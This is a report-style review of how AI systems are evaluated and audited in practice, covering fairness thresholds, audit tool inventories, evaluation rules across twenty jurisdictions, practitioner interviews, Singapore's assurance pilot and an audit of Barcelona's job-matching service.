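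Suppose again that a bank approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another. The ratio is 75%, so the bank fails. If it approved 48% from the second group, the ratio would be 80% and it would pass, despite a gap of 12 percentage points. That rule gives a definite result, but other criteria do not. One criterion for transparency is that a good explanation should be "sparse", which leaves an evaluator to decide how sparse. Rismani and colleagues accept that the right threshold depends on the use and on how much risk people will tolerate. Like the guidance on benchmarks, the research behind it typically lacks pass marks.

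Setting a threshold would be easier if researchers knew how much harm went with each score. Rismani and colleagues found no case of researchers tracing a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. The HONEST score, for instance, is the proportion of a model's completions that contain offensive language. It can indicate a problem, but it doesn't show whether anyone read the completions or how they felt about them.

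This result partly reflects where they looked. Computing papers that propose a measure seldom include a field trial, and a study like the trial of Letrus in Brazilian schools would probably appear in an education or economics journal. Still, people who build AI systems get their measures mainly from the computing literature, which gives them little idea of how a system that scores badly will affect people.

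### The same pattern in tests of generative AI

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, looked at safety tests that someone had actually applied to a generative system. They sorted the tests into three layers:

- Capability: what the system and its technical parts do, including the data behind them.
- Human interaction: what happens to people who use the system or see its output.
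- Systemic impact: the effects on institutions, the economy or the natural environment.

Evaluators study misinformation differently at each layer. A capability test can show that a model states falsehoods. Finding out whether people believe them requires an experiment with human participants, and the result may depend on whether the output carries a label. Whether the falsehoods damage public trust in the news also depends on factors such as whether fact-checking institutions exist. Evaluators can work on the layers in any order or all at once.

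Weidinger and colleagues found that the tests clustered at the capability layer, and that few covered human interaction or systemic impact. Three quarters of the tests were for text, four were for audio and none were for video. Even subjects that looked well covered had large gaps. Of the 83 tests of whether systems misrepresent or demean groups of people, 14 were about gender and occupation, and several others covered only gender or skin colour. Religion, age, disability and social class received much less attention.

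The 2023 collection consists of tests that its authors, all at Google DeepMind, and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023. This method is less systematic than a database search and probably favours the kind of test that AI developers run. The date matters more, because generative systems had been in wide use for less than a year, and studying what happens to a newsroom or a school takes longer than running a benchmark. Two studies that involved users, NIST's ARIA pilot and the experiment with caseworkers, came later. The imbalance may well have shrunk since, but the collection can't show by how much.

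### Why process looks both common and neglected

So far the counts suggest that evaluators concentrate on models and outputs. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, found something that looks like the opposite. They collected 390 tools for auditing AI between August 2022 and September 2023, starting from academic audits, news articles, government reports and existing lists, and sorted them by their purpose in an audit. The totals in their text differ from those in their table:

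| Purpose | Tools, according to the text | Tools, according to the table |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and managing standards | 184 | 194 |
| Analysing performance | 116 | 126 |
| Discovering harms | 43 | 45 |
| Collecting data | 42 | 43 |
| Advocating for change | 13 | 14 |
| Giving auditors access to models and data | 12 | 13 |
| Communicating results | 2 | 2 |

The columns add up to 412 and 437, both more than 390, presumably because some tools have more than one purpose. The groups are in the same order in both columns, with standards, which include checklists, documentation templates and statements of principle, well ahead. Only 8% of the tools in the standards group include any code or data, whereas most tools in every other group do.

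But the lead depends heavily on what counts as a tool. Ojewale and colleagues used a broad definition, and 75 of the 184 are statements of principle or similar documents, which set out an organisation's general aims for AI. If none of those 75 also belongs elsewhere in the group, removing them leaves 109, slightly fewer than the 116 tools for analysing performance. A county agency could do very little with a declaration that AI should be fair, but it could do more with the 41 checklists and other self-assessments.

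Kuehnert and colleagues wanted tools with concrete instructions, so they left out statements of principle. One of the five reviews they went through was by Ojewale and colleagues and covered 390 tools, yet Kuehnert's team kept only 226 tools from all its sources combined. The two collections therefore overlap, and they differ largely because Kuehnert's team was much stricter about what to include.

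The teams also sorted tools by different properties. Ojewale and colleagues put model cards in the standards group because a developer fills in a template, while Kuehnert and colleagues put them under statistical modelling, the stage the cards describe. Both classifications are right, because a process document can describe a technical stage.

A team can compute the gap between two approval rates, but a question like "Did you ask the caseworkers what they needed?" has no useful numerical answer. Rismani and colleagues were looking for numerical measures, so their collection would have left out such a question no matter how many companies asked it. The choice of what to count also affects the result within a single framework, AI Verify. Most of its items concern process, but a count of only its technical tests would include only tests run on the system.

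There are therefore plenty of documents about process, though many are too vague to use. Far fewer concrete tools cover the start of a project or the period after launch, and fewer still are meant for the people who will use the system or be affected by its decisions. Ojewale and colleagues found only six methods for setting standards with affected groups, which fits the low figures for communities and end users in the stricter count.

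All these collections lean towards the English-speaking world. Ojewale and colleagues tried translated searches on engines such as Baidu and added regional keywords such as "African", but found no new tools. They saw this as a weakness of their search and thought such tools probably existed.

### What governments publish

*Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a survey for the non-profit research group World Privacy Forum, covers tools from governments and international bodies on every inhabited continent. Examples are a procurement process from Chile, scored self-assessments from Canada, Dubai and a university in Ghana, and a New Zealand procedure for reducing an algorithm's risks throughout its life. The types of tool include general guidance, questionnaires, step-by-step procedures, technical methods and software, and some tools produce a score or classification.

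This mixture is wider than that in the academic collections and includes plenty on process. But Kaye and Dixon focused more on the tools' quality than on their number. More than 38% of the tools they reviewed mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three measures that researchers had found problematic for the purpose, as did at least 12 entries in the OECD's large online catalogue of tools. Only some publishers had checked the quality of their tools, and they did not always follow a recognised standard.

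The 38% figure probably overstates the share of tools that would mislead a user, because a tool that only mentions a measure counts the same as one that builds it into its software. The sample was also limited, and the research ended in October 2023. Even so, a government's name on a tool is poor evidence that anyone has tested it, and an official score can do more damage than an obscure one because more people will believe it.

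### What evaluation rules examine in twenty jurisdictions

The most recent count looks at government rules that call for evaluation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 19 countries and territories and the European Union. None is home to a developer of the most advanced models, so the sample excludes the United States and China. The paper includes laws, guidance, strategies and unpassed bills on general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task), collected up to 30 July 2026.

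Schwab and colleagues found 136 evaluation rules in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions. They counted a provision only if it required a particular party to measure or check something and specified what. A duty to have an annual audit, for example, did not count if the provision didn't specify what the auditor should examine.

Some evaluation methods produce new evidence about a model, such as safety tests and adversarial tests, while others check an existing claim or the person making it, such as audits, certification and accreditation. Safety testing is the most common single method, with 21 provisions calling for it. But overall the rules call more often for checks than for new evidence about the model, roughly the reverse of the pattern in the research literature. Only two provisions call for a test of what a model adds to what its users could already do, one in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose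 models and one in the UK AI Security Institute's approach to evaluation. Four call for a test of whether people can stop or override a system, three of them in a single framework from New South Wales.

Most provisions specify a method but not the benchmark, the threshold or what would count as failure. Rismani and colleagues found the same omission in research papers. It has worse consequences in a rule, because a company can satisfy a requirement to "test for safety" with almost any test if the rule doesn't define a pass.

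Of the 136 provisions, 90 provide for companies to assess themselves and 30 allow for an independent third party, with some counted in both groups because they offer a choice. The independent checks usually come from older kinds of regulation. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for instance, wants the firms it licenses to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year, much as it would for any other supplier.

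Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law. Schwab and colleagues say in their detailed findings that two of the six apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's framework law. But in their summary they say that no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on a model's developer. The paper is a working draft, and the Korean law is worth checking before relying on either statement.

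A document's legal form can also mislead readers about how binding it is in practice. An expert on Japan told Schwab and colleagues that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan's guideline on buying generative AI for government isn't a law, but a supplier that wants the contract has to complete its check sheets, and the system must be checked again after a major model update. The team could learn this only from interviews, and it conducted few. It also chose the jurisdictions deliberately and counted one record per section of a document, so a long guideline can contribute more provisions than a short, strict law. The team did search in several languages, using AI-assisted translation where no member read the original well enough.

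Most of the duties apply to systems in particular uses rather than to models based on their capabilities. Forty-three provisions apply to the organisation that deploys a system and 40 to the provider. An agency that buys a chatbot is therefore about as likely as its vendor to be responsible for an evaluation, but it will have more trouble finding a suitable tool, because most validated tools are intended for developers and fewer than a quarter address deployment.

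## What practitioners say and do with these tools

Few people who evaluate AI systems professionally seem to follow a published framework from start to finish. They write their own tests, borrow pieces from several tools, and rely heavily on their own judgement and that of experts. Researchers have found this among product teams, charities and auditors.

### How product teams test

Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent account in *Results-Actionability Gap*. Between February and May 2025, they interviewed 19 people who work on products built on language models, including tools for case management and municipal services. Most of them used another company's model and could change only what surrounded it, such as the prompt or how the system searches for documents.

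Seventeen of the participants collected feedback from users, 15 consulted experts such as lawyers, and 13 used some kind of automated test. Twelve described "vibe checks", in which a developer or designer tries some prompts and sees whether the answers feel right. One participant, who was building a creative writing assistant, did this fairly methodically. She ran the same kind of prompt for different fictional characters, asked herself whether each answer sounded like a real person, and recorded scores in a large spreadsheet.

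Automated tests often disappointed participants. Several looked at public benchmarks when choosing a model, but none ran a large benchmark suite on a finished product, and one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless". Only three used a language model as a judge. Published frameworks didn't help much either. A researcher at a large company complained that "none of them have been tested in product", and said her team ended up building its own methods.

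Van der Maden and colleagues think informal checks suit language models, because the same prompt can produce different answers and people may reasonably disagree about which is best. They want researchers to make these checks more systematic instead of trying to replace them. That seems right for a first look at a system, but a team will miss problems that none of its members would notice. Another participant's team saw nothing wrong with its chatbot's tone until a young Black woman tried it and found it patronising. Similarly, the benefits vendor's engineers could have checked their chatbot informally for months without asking it about students.

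Teams with much more money work in a similar way. Van der Maden and colleagues summarise a study of Microsoft in which Nahar and colleagues conducted 26 interviews and collected 332 survey responses. Teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing, and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms.

### Scores that lead nowhere

Seventeen of the 19 participants had trouble turning their results into improvements, partly because the cause of a problem can be hard to find. A designer working on municipal services pointed out that a team can't tell what to change from a score of 4.6 out of ten. The fault may lie in the prompt, the model, the document search or some combination of them. The complaint about the patronising chatbot was clear, but the right fix could have been a different tone, a different persona or shorter answers.

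Teams also often haven't decided what a bad score means. One participant, who worked on case management software, asked what her team would do if the product scored 0.5 for groundedness, a measure of how well the retrieved documents support its answers. The best reply she got was that the team would monitor trends. When she asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody answered.

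The study treats these as one problem, but an organisation that buys AI can separate them. The benefits agency can't repair the chatbot, so once it has set a minimum score and chosen someone to enforce it, it can leave the vendor to work out which component is at fault.

One participant borrowed a method from safety engineering that helps with diagnosis. The team lists outcomes it wants to avoid, turns them into requirements, and ties every test to a requirement. For the benefits chatbot, the list might include telling an eligible student that she can't get food assistance. A failed test then shows which requirement the system broke, although engineers may still have to search for the cause. The same participant warned that when evaluators report problems late in development, the product usually launches anyway, with faults that nobody will ever pay to fix.

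The study is useful for its detailed accounts of these problems, but it can't show how common they are across the industry, because the researchers recruited their 19 participants through professional networks, social media and conferences.

### What auditors lack

Ojewale and colleagues held 27 interviews with 35 people who audit AI or build tools for auditing it. The interviewees worked at 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms.

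Some practitioners found the available templates too vague. An auditor at a large technology company said many organisations don't know where to start. Others thought the templates focused too narrowly on fairness, and one wanted help with "the non-fairness components of an audit". A team of government auditors had been combining open-source tools to cover explainability, privacy and transparency, which took expertise that many organisations lack.

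Practitioners complained even more often about getting access to data. One auditor said companies mostly let in people willing to say nice things about the technology. Outsiders therefore write their own software to collect data from websites, but it breaks constantly, and they worry about legal action for violating a site's terms of service. One journalist who works this way still preferred it to inside access, because a system's outputs are what affect people's lives. A government auditor who did have data said 90% of the work was finding out what the tables and columns meant and whether it made sense to join them. Ojewale and colleagues found no tool designed for that job.

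They also cite an earlier survey as showing that 62% of 152 audit practitioners used existing tools and 7% used a standardised framework. In that survey, *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 2022), only 56 of the 152 respondents had ever taken part in an audit. The 62% is everyone except the 38% who used none of the ready-made tools on a list, so it includes anyone who had used even one. The 7% used a standardised framework *and* set of tools. Questions about audit practice typically drew 43 to 46 answers, and with that many answers, 7% would be about three people. The survey predates ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework, so the share may have risen.

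More than three quarters of the auditors examined accuracy and fairness, while only about half examined how the company had engineered the system. Nineteen of 46 said it was critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, but only two linked to documents showing they had done so. Confidentiality agreements may explain some of the difference.

Of 43 auditors in the survey, 28 had no commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time, and 23 had no power to require changes before deployment. Four in five had recommended changes that the organisation never made. Better instructions might help the product teams, who often didn't know what to change, but would do little for auditors whose clients can decline to make the changes they recommend.

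### Charities start with the biggest risk

*How AI evaluation works in practice* (Fuletra and You, 2026) reports interviews by the research organisation IDinsight with organisations that build or deploy AI in health, justice and social protection. These organisations began with whatever was most likely to make the project fail, rather than working through the four-level development framework in order, from the model's answers to the effects on people's lives.

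Some organisations focused on the danger of harmful advice, and others on whether anyone would use the product. RightWalk Foundation first examined whether its AI agent helped people find their way around a government apprenticeship portal. Cliniva, a women's health provider, built a rough WhatsApp chatbot and showed it to users before testing the model's answers rigorously. If the benefits vendor had shown users a rough version first, it could have learned in a week that caseworkers wanted help with missing payslips.

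Most of the organisations also ran some checks on the model. In medicine and law, they relied on experts, who are slow and expensive. Intelehealth, which supports doctors who treat patients remotely, used to have physicians review most of the AI's diagnoses and treatment recommendations. It has started to use language models trained on the physicians' reviews as judges. It also treats how much doctors edit as a sign of quality, but this measure is as ambiguous as the override rate in the UK testing framework.

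Few practitioners could wait years for a randomised trial, and their products would have changed in the meantime, so they measured earlier results that they hoped would lead to the final goal. Some of these measures are much closer to the goal than others. Pinky Promise, a reproductive health service, tracks whether patients' symptoms go away, which is nearly the goal itself. Adalat AI, which makes tools for courts, tracks productivity, but a court could process documents faster without deciding cases any sooner or more fairly.

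IDinsight found that people take the framework's four levels out of order. This finding is more believable because IDinsight is turning the framework into a practical playbook with two of the organisations behind it, and so had little reason to reach that conclusion. Fuletra and You want the playbook to let teams start with their most pressing question.

### Easy to use is not the same as effective

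Complaints that evaluation tools don't suit real work predate today's chatbots. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recount that in 2019 Holstein and colleagues interviewed machine learning teams at companies and concluded that the designers of tools for assessing bias rarely understood the challenges those teams faced. Other researchers later compared six open-source fairness toolkits and watched practitioners try two of them for the first time. At the time, teams usually trained a model for a particular task. Many now build on a general model from another company, so they can't use the parts of a fairness library that adjust training data, and they have gained few tools that suit them better.

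In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) looked at toolmakers rather than users and examined how anyone checks that such tools work. They searched for tools in late 2022 and listed 243, then removed 98 that were unavailable, too abstract or not really tools. They chose 27 of the remaining 145 for variety and analysed 37 publications about them.

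They distinguish a tool's *usability*, which is how easily its intended users can use it, from its *effectiveness*, which is how far using it causes the result its makers want, such as less misuse of data. Most of the publications dealt with usability. Only four discussed effectiveness directly. Two of these studied it, both for workshop guides, a third asserted that its guide was effective, and the fourth pointed out that measures of user experience miss part of what makes a project succeed. Many of the tools that Kuehnert and colleagues counted as validated may therefore have passed only a usability test.

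A test of a datasheet template can leave out the people who decide whether the datasheet makes a difference. Suppose a researcher gives an engineer a well-known public dataset and an hour to fill in the template. He finishes without difficulty and says he would happily use it again. At work, his manager may not give him the hour. If he does fill it in, the colleague who chooses the test questions may never read it, or may read it and change nothing.

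Berman and colleagues found that real evaluations had much the same weakness. Participants typically tried a tool alone, often on public data about loans or reoffending. Some researchers recruited only from their own large technology company, and others relied on computer science students.

Usability can conflict with effectiveness. Many of these tools are meant to disrupt how people normally work, so a tool that fits easily into a busy schedule may do so because it requires no real change. One publication compared an automated tool with an interactive one and noted that automation saves time but may leave users with a poorer understanding, because they explore less. People may also trust a tool too much if it is very easy to use.

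Berman and colleagues suggest learning from education and medicine, where researchers compare groups that do and don't receive an intervention. They acknowledge that software is hard to test this way because it may change during a trial, but point out that schools do too. Their sample was neither random nor exhaustive, so four in 37 isn't an estimate for all tools. Companies may also have unpublished evidence, but an agency choosing a tool can't use it.

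### Experiments with and without a tool

Controlled experiments on practitioners are rare. In one, reported in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) asked 23 machine learning engineers to think aloud while exploring an unfamiliar set of photographs. Only some of the engineers had a datasheet. Boyd asked them to imagine working for a chain of jewellery stores that wanted to detect faces, then recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour.

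Boyd had planted several ethical problems in the task. Some concerned privacy and treating people as suspects before they had done anything. Another was in the data, where about 89% of the 171 images appeared to show white people and 71% showed men, so a system trained on them might work badly for everyone else. Boyd recorded when participants noticed an ethical problem and what information they used to understand it. Those with a datasheet noticed problems earlier and more often, and relied on it extensively to understand them.

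This is a good result for datasheets because it concerns what people did as well as whether they liked the form. But engineers who notice a problem still have to act on it, and these engineers had no manager to persuade and no launch date to meet. They also received a finished datasheet, which at work somebody would have to write. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when participants may have been unusually alert to race and policing. That wouldn't by itself explain the difference between the groups, but engineers at another time might notice less, with or without a datasheet.

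A datasheet also helps only those who open it. In *JupyterLab in Retrograde*, Harrison, Bryson and colleagues (2024) instead tested software that warns data scientists as they write code, for example when they use a sensitive characteristic or overlook missing data. Their experiment had 51 participants, still a small number. Both experiments studied individuals using one tool. To test a whole framework such as NIST's in this way, researchers would have to compare organisations, which is much harder to arrange.

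### One template or many

The auditors whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed wanted standard templates, which save effort and make results easier to communicate, but they also wanted guidance that fits the particular system under audit. It is hard to provide both in one document. For example, a list of forbidden words may work well for a customer service chatbot, but a participant in van der Maden and colleagues' study explained that it fails for a music catalogue because lyrics contain every bad word there is and some artists choose offensive names on purpose.

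Datasheets began as a single template for every kind of data, and specialised versions have since appeared. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) treats the original as a general starting point and mentions versions for art and health. The health version, *Healthsheet* (2022), draws on interviews with 21 experts who create or use health data. Specialised questions should catch more of the problems in each field, but a buyer comparing datasets from different fields will find fewer answers to the same questions.

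People who work on audits disagree about whether the law should define what an AI audit involves. In Costanza-Chock and colleagues' survey, 47% of respondents wanted regulation to define this explicitly, and 53% wanted it to provide only standards and guidelines. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the auditing company Parity, feared that if the law required "audits" without defining them, disingenuous firms would rush to sell them. Cathy O'Neil, who ran another auditing company, feared that any legal definition would be too narrow.

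A participant from a large technology company offered Ojewale and colleagues a compromise, which he or she called "must, could, should". "Must" is a legal minimum in non-technical language. "Should" gives precise and technically feasible ways to meet it. "Could" describes ideal practice for organisations that want to do more. For a benefits chatbot, the three parts might look like this:

- Must: test the chatbot before launch on the kinds of question that caseworkers will ask it.
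- Should: take the test questions from each office's recent enquiries, and report accuracy separately for students and other groups with special rules.
- Could: introduce the chatbot in randomly chosen offices first, and compare processing times and errors with the rest.

The minimum could be the same for everyone, and the "should" part could vary by field. Many organisations would no doubt stop at the minimum, so it would have to be worth meeting. The "should" part would take the most work, because experts in every field would have to write it and keep it up to date. The EU's AI Act will have something like the first two parts once the technical standards that explain its general duties are finished.

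## What happened when whole systems were assessed

Some evaluators have assessed complete AI systems in the organisations that built or used them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed the people behind two systems, specialist firms tested 17 applications in a pilot run from Singapore, and an auditor followed nearly 500,000 records through a public job-matching service in Barcelona.

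### A rubric with 82 grades

Kim and colleagues, the Carnegie Mellon team, thought that existing frameworks left five gaps. They wanted theirs to:

1. examine both the process and its outcomes (whatever each stage yields)
2. cover every lifecycle stage and every group involved
3. give assessors clear instructions
4. produce concrete recommendations
5. come with evidence that it is usable and effective

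An assessor first finds out who filled each of six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities. A responsibility matrix sets these roles against the lifecycle stages, and each cell should show how involved a group was at that stage. Kim and colleagues leave the cells blank because they think the answers depend on the system. This gap matters because a top grade for consulting stakeholders requires each group's involvement to match the matrix.

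The assessor then interviews people in each role. Some questions are compulsory, such as whether leaders formally assessed the system's value. Others are asked only if time permits, such as which stakeholders the leaders talked to and what alternatives to AI they considered. An assessor in a hurry could skip the questions most likely to expose the benefits vendor's mistake. But the assessor also asks everyone general questions about every stage, so a caseworker could raise the mistake then.

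The interviews supply the evidence for grading the process. For the outcomes, the assessor collects the data, code, models and documentation. The grades come from a "maturity matrix" that covers 41 topics, each graded once for process and once for outcome. One topic is organisational feasibility, which is about whether the system suits the way people already work:

| Grade | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
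| 1. Lagging | The team has not considered how people do the task now or how the AI system would fit in | The existing arrangement is better in every relevant respect |
| 2. Basic | The team has considered how people do the task now, but may lack approval for how the system will fit in | The system fits in somewhat, but not well, given the changes to people's work |
| 3. Intermediate | The team has approval for how the system will fit in, but could ask more people or read more documents | The system mostly fits in, despite some major changes to people's work |
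| 4. Industry-Leading | The team has considered how the system will fit in and has approval | The system fits in and follows the organisation's best practices |

The benefits vendor would get "Lagging" for process because nobody asked how caseworkers look up answers today. The assessor bases recommendations on the next grade up, so would tell the vendor to find this out. Few other process frameworks turn a bad finding into an instruction so directly.

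The outcome column is harder to apply, and two competent assessors could easily disagree about how to rate the benefits chatbot. It left processing times and errors unchanged, so the old arrangement wasn't clearly better in every respect, as "Lagging" requires. But "Basic" describes a system that fits in at least a little, and most caseworkers had stopped opening the chatbot.

Some of the wording is wrong. In the outcome rows on stakeholder engagement for the early stages and for data, a team's grade rises as some, then most, then all of the stakeholders' input has *not* been incorporated. Read literally, this gives the top grade to a team that used none of the input. The deployment row is worded correctly, so this is obviously a slip, but anyone who had graded a real system on those rows would probably have noticed it.

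Finally, the assessor converts the 82 grades into a rating for each group of stages and one for the whole system:

1. The assessor did not have enough access to judge.
2. The system falls below baseline expectations.
3. It meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it follows best practice.
4. It follows best practice.

A system's worst grade determines its overall rating. A single "Lagging" row gives the whole system a 2, and a single "Basic" row caps it at 3. If the assessor can't grade a row for lack of access, the system gets a 1. This stops a team from making up for a neglected question with good paperwork on other questions. But a vendor expecting a "Lagging" grade could withhold a document and get "not enough access" instead, so customers should read the individual grades as well as the overall rating.

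### Two systems, seen through interviews

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on the document-tagging tool mentioned earlier, which nobody had asked for. They interviewed four employees for one to two hours each. A leader told them the project came from the firm's eagerness to "show that they're doing something in the AI domain". There had been little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. The leader had joined later and had no part in the original decision, so this account may be second-hand, but it fits what the designer said.

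Four to eight hours of interviews provided a lot of information. Someone who read only the project's files might have found a respectable business case.

The other system helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. It was still in testing and validation, and three successive teams had worked on it. Three of the seven interviewees were end-users. One of them wanted to know how the model would affect people but had no way of finding out, and also struggled to answer questions about stages that had taken place long before.

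Kim and colleagues suggest that an organisation with little money may benefit most from an assessment at the value proposition stage, because early mistakes are cheaper to fix and because staff turnover had left gaps in what people knew about both projects. That seems right, but their evidence comes from assessing both systems retrospectively, so nobody knows whether the tagging tool's managers would have listened to an early assessment. Leaders who mainly want to be seen doing something with AI may not welcome a recommendation to stop.

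More seriously, the pilots tested only half the framework. The researchers collected no data, model results or documentation, so they lacked the evidence the outcome grades require. On a strict reading of their rules, both systems would get a 1 for inadequate access. They had also designed the matrix partly around the first pilot and revised the interview questions before the second. This is a sensible way to develop a tool, but it makes the first pilot a weak test. They interviewed no end-users of the tagging tool and nobody in need of housing. One housing worker thought people in that position might not understand the questions at all.

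Kim and colleagues also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance, who worked in finance, the car industry and a non-profit. The experts had seen a presentation of about ten minutes but had not used the framework. Most found it comprehensive and easy to learn, but they disagreed on whether it was specific enough. One said several times that it was too high-level, while another found it clear enough but less suitable for general-purpose AI. Some warned that assessors with different skills would reach different judgements. A lawyer at a car company could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to such an assessment, but others thought firms might be more willing if the process were tailored to their industry. Kim and colleagues accept that the incentives for such assessments don't yet exist.

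### Seventeen applications on test

The organisers of Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot deliberately excluded the kind of work Kim and colleagues did. Under the ground rules in the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, participants had to focus on technical testing rather than process compliance, which the foundation's AI Verify checklist covers. An outside firm had to test the whole application, including its documents and instructions, and not only the language model inside it. Despite the pilot's name, these were third-party output tests, not assurance as this report defines it.

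The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how 16 specialist firms tested applications from 17 organisations. Twelve of the applications were for internal users and five were for external users. They included a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports, an airport's chatbot and a bank's program for drafting emails to clients. Most deployers worried about accuracy and robustness, breaking their industry's rules, and harmful content.

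Public benchmarks were of little use for most of this testing. Testers used them on only five applications, mainly for general risks such as toxic content. They simulated unusual situations for ten applications, used application-specific test data for nine, and tried to make seven misbehave. Most testers relied on a language model, human reviewers or both to mark the answers.

Martin Saerbeck of Aiquris, one of the testing firms, called running tests and computing numbers "the easy part". He found it harder to know which tests to run and how to interpret the results. Participants in 13 of the 17 cases had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Others struggled with confidentiality rules, slow connections to the application, or experts who had no time to mark answers.

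Choosing the tests took so long that most testers ran only a few hundred cases, which is enough to find common faults. If a fault affects 1% of answers at random, 300 cases have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of showing it at least once. If it affects one answer in 10,000, the chance is about 3%. Catching so rare a fault with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. In a guest article in the report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI puts the number at about 10,000, but that many prompts would catch the fault only about 63% of the time.

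Testers also learned to check what a metric measures, even when its name is familiar. One version of "faithfulness" counts statements that the source documents support, while another counts statements that the documents don't contradict. If the policy manual gives no deadline for appeals and the benefits chatbot invents one, the answer fails on the first version but passes on the second.

At Changi General Hospital, testers also looked inside the application, which extracts facts from patients' reports and recommends follow-up care based on medical guidelines. A standard score for summary quality may treat all facts as equally important, but a colonoscopy summary that omits the number of polyps could be useless. The testing firm, Softserve, therefore added two checks. It compared the extracted facts with an expert's list, and it ran the extracted facts through the guidelines' decision tree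 to see what the recommendation should have been. If the facts are right and the recommendation is wrong, engineers know which step to fix. Many of the product teams that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed lacked this information.

The organisers make four recommendations:

- Test the risks that matter for the particular use.
- Expect to have to create test data.
- Examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answers.
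- Use language models as judges, but design them carefully and check them against human marks.

They also want human experts involved throughout. Following the first recommendation requires a decision about process. Some participants worked down from a long list of risks, while others started with what mattered to the deployer and the people affected. Even though the pilot excluded process compliance, much of the effort went into deciding what the system was for and how it could do harm.

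The organisers did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot can't show how good the applications were or whether anyone fixed the faults the testers found. One of its aims was to help create a market for outside testing, and the firms that contributed advice to the report sell such tests. According to the OECD, the pilot has continued in another form since July 2025 as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox.

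### Following job seekers through a public agency

In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited a system in everyday use at Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, which finds candidates for employers through a commercial platform called TalentClue. The data cover about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022.

The audit divides recruitment into seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst turns it into keywords and filters. TalentClue runs the search and returns a set of profiles. The analyst picks a shortlist, and the employer interviews candidates and makes the final choice.

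Galdón-Clavell first compared the beginning of this sequence with the end. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. By that measure the service looks fair. The shortlists look different once one separates the types of job:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
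| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Two of these ratios fall below 0.80, the rule-of-thumb threshold that the bank failed to meet in the earlier example. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the candidates the search matched and 14.6% of those on the shortlists. The vacancies matched to women also offered minimum salaries that were €1,147 lower on average, with a gap in 15 of the 20 sectors.

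The auditor found other problems by examining how the agency worked. Analysts could filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. The agency also kept no record of search terms, the candidates a search left out, or the reasons for rejecting someone. It didn't know how TalentClue matched or ranked people, because the vendor kept that secret. The auditor couldn't establish whether the platform did anything more sophisticated than matching words.

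Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the model's output alone would have passed this system. That is true of an audit that compares people registered with people hired. But the ratios in the table also measure output, and a tester could calculate them without interviewing anyone. Even a simple comparison at the shortlisting stage would have revealed the overall gap between men and women, which was about 6.5 percentage points in 2017. These figures are therefore strong evidence for testing at the right stage and breaking down the results, while the missing records are better evidence for examining the organisation as well.

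The reassuring comparison also rests on poor data, since the agency did not systematically collect information on what happened after it sent employers a shortlist. There are other weak points:

- About 24% of records don't give the candidate's gender, and none include qualifications or experience. The audit therefore can't show how far the gaps come from the candidates, the platform or the analysts.
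- No candidates aged 55 or over appear in the data, although they make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The service may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.
- Non-binary candidates had a much lower shortlisting rate than men, but there were only 285 records for them, of which about ten led to a shortlist.
- One figure must be wrong. The audit gives the size of the non-EU group as 242 and the share forwarded to employers as 0.077%, which would be about a fifth of a person.

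Galdón-Clavell is open about most of these limits and does not claim to have found the cause of the gaps.

The gap in shortlisting shrank to less than 1.3 points by 2022. Over the same period the overall shortlisting rate halved, from about 18% to about 9%, which alone would have cut the gap to a little over 3 points. Women's relative position therefore seems to have improved too, though nobody knows why. An audit done only in 2017 would have found a much more serious problem than one done only in 2022. Galdón-Clavell therefore wants agencies to monitor fairness continuously, record their searches, and insist on access to vendors' evaluations before buying.

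### The case for evaluating impacts

In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) urge evaluators to "evaluate impacts, not models". They draw this lesson from the work of Eticas, Galdon Clavell's group, which has audited AI systems for a decade. A model affects nobody until an organisation builds it into a system and people act on what it produces. Benchmarks often use the wrong language or describe the wrong population, especially outside rich countries. Auditors can study what happened to people without seeing inside the model, so a company's secrecy is less of an obstacle than it appears. Developers also have a reason to prevent harm if they expect someone to measure it.

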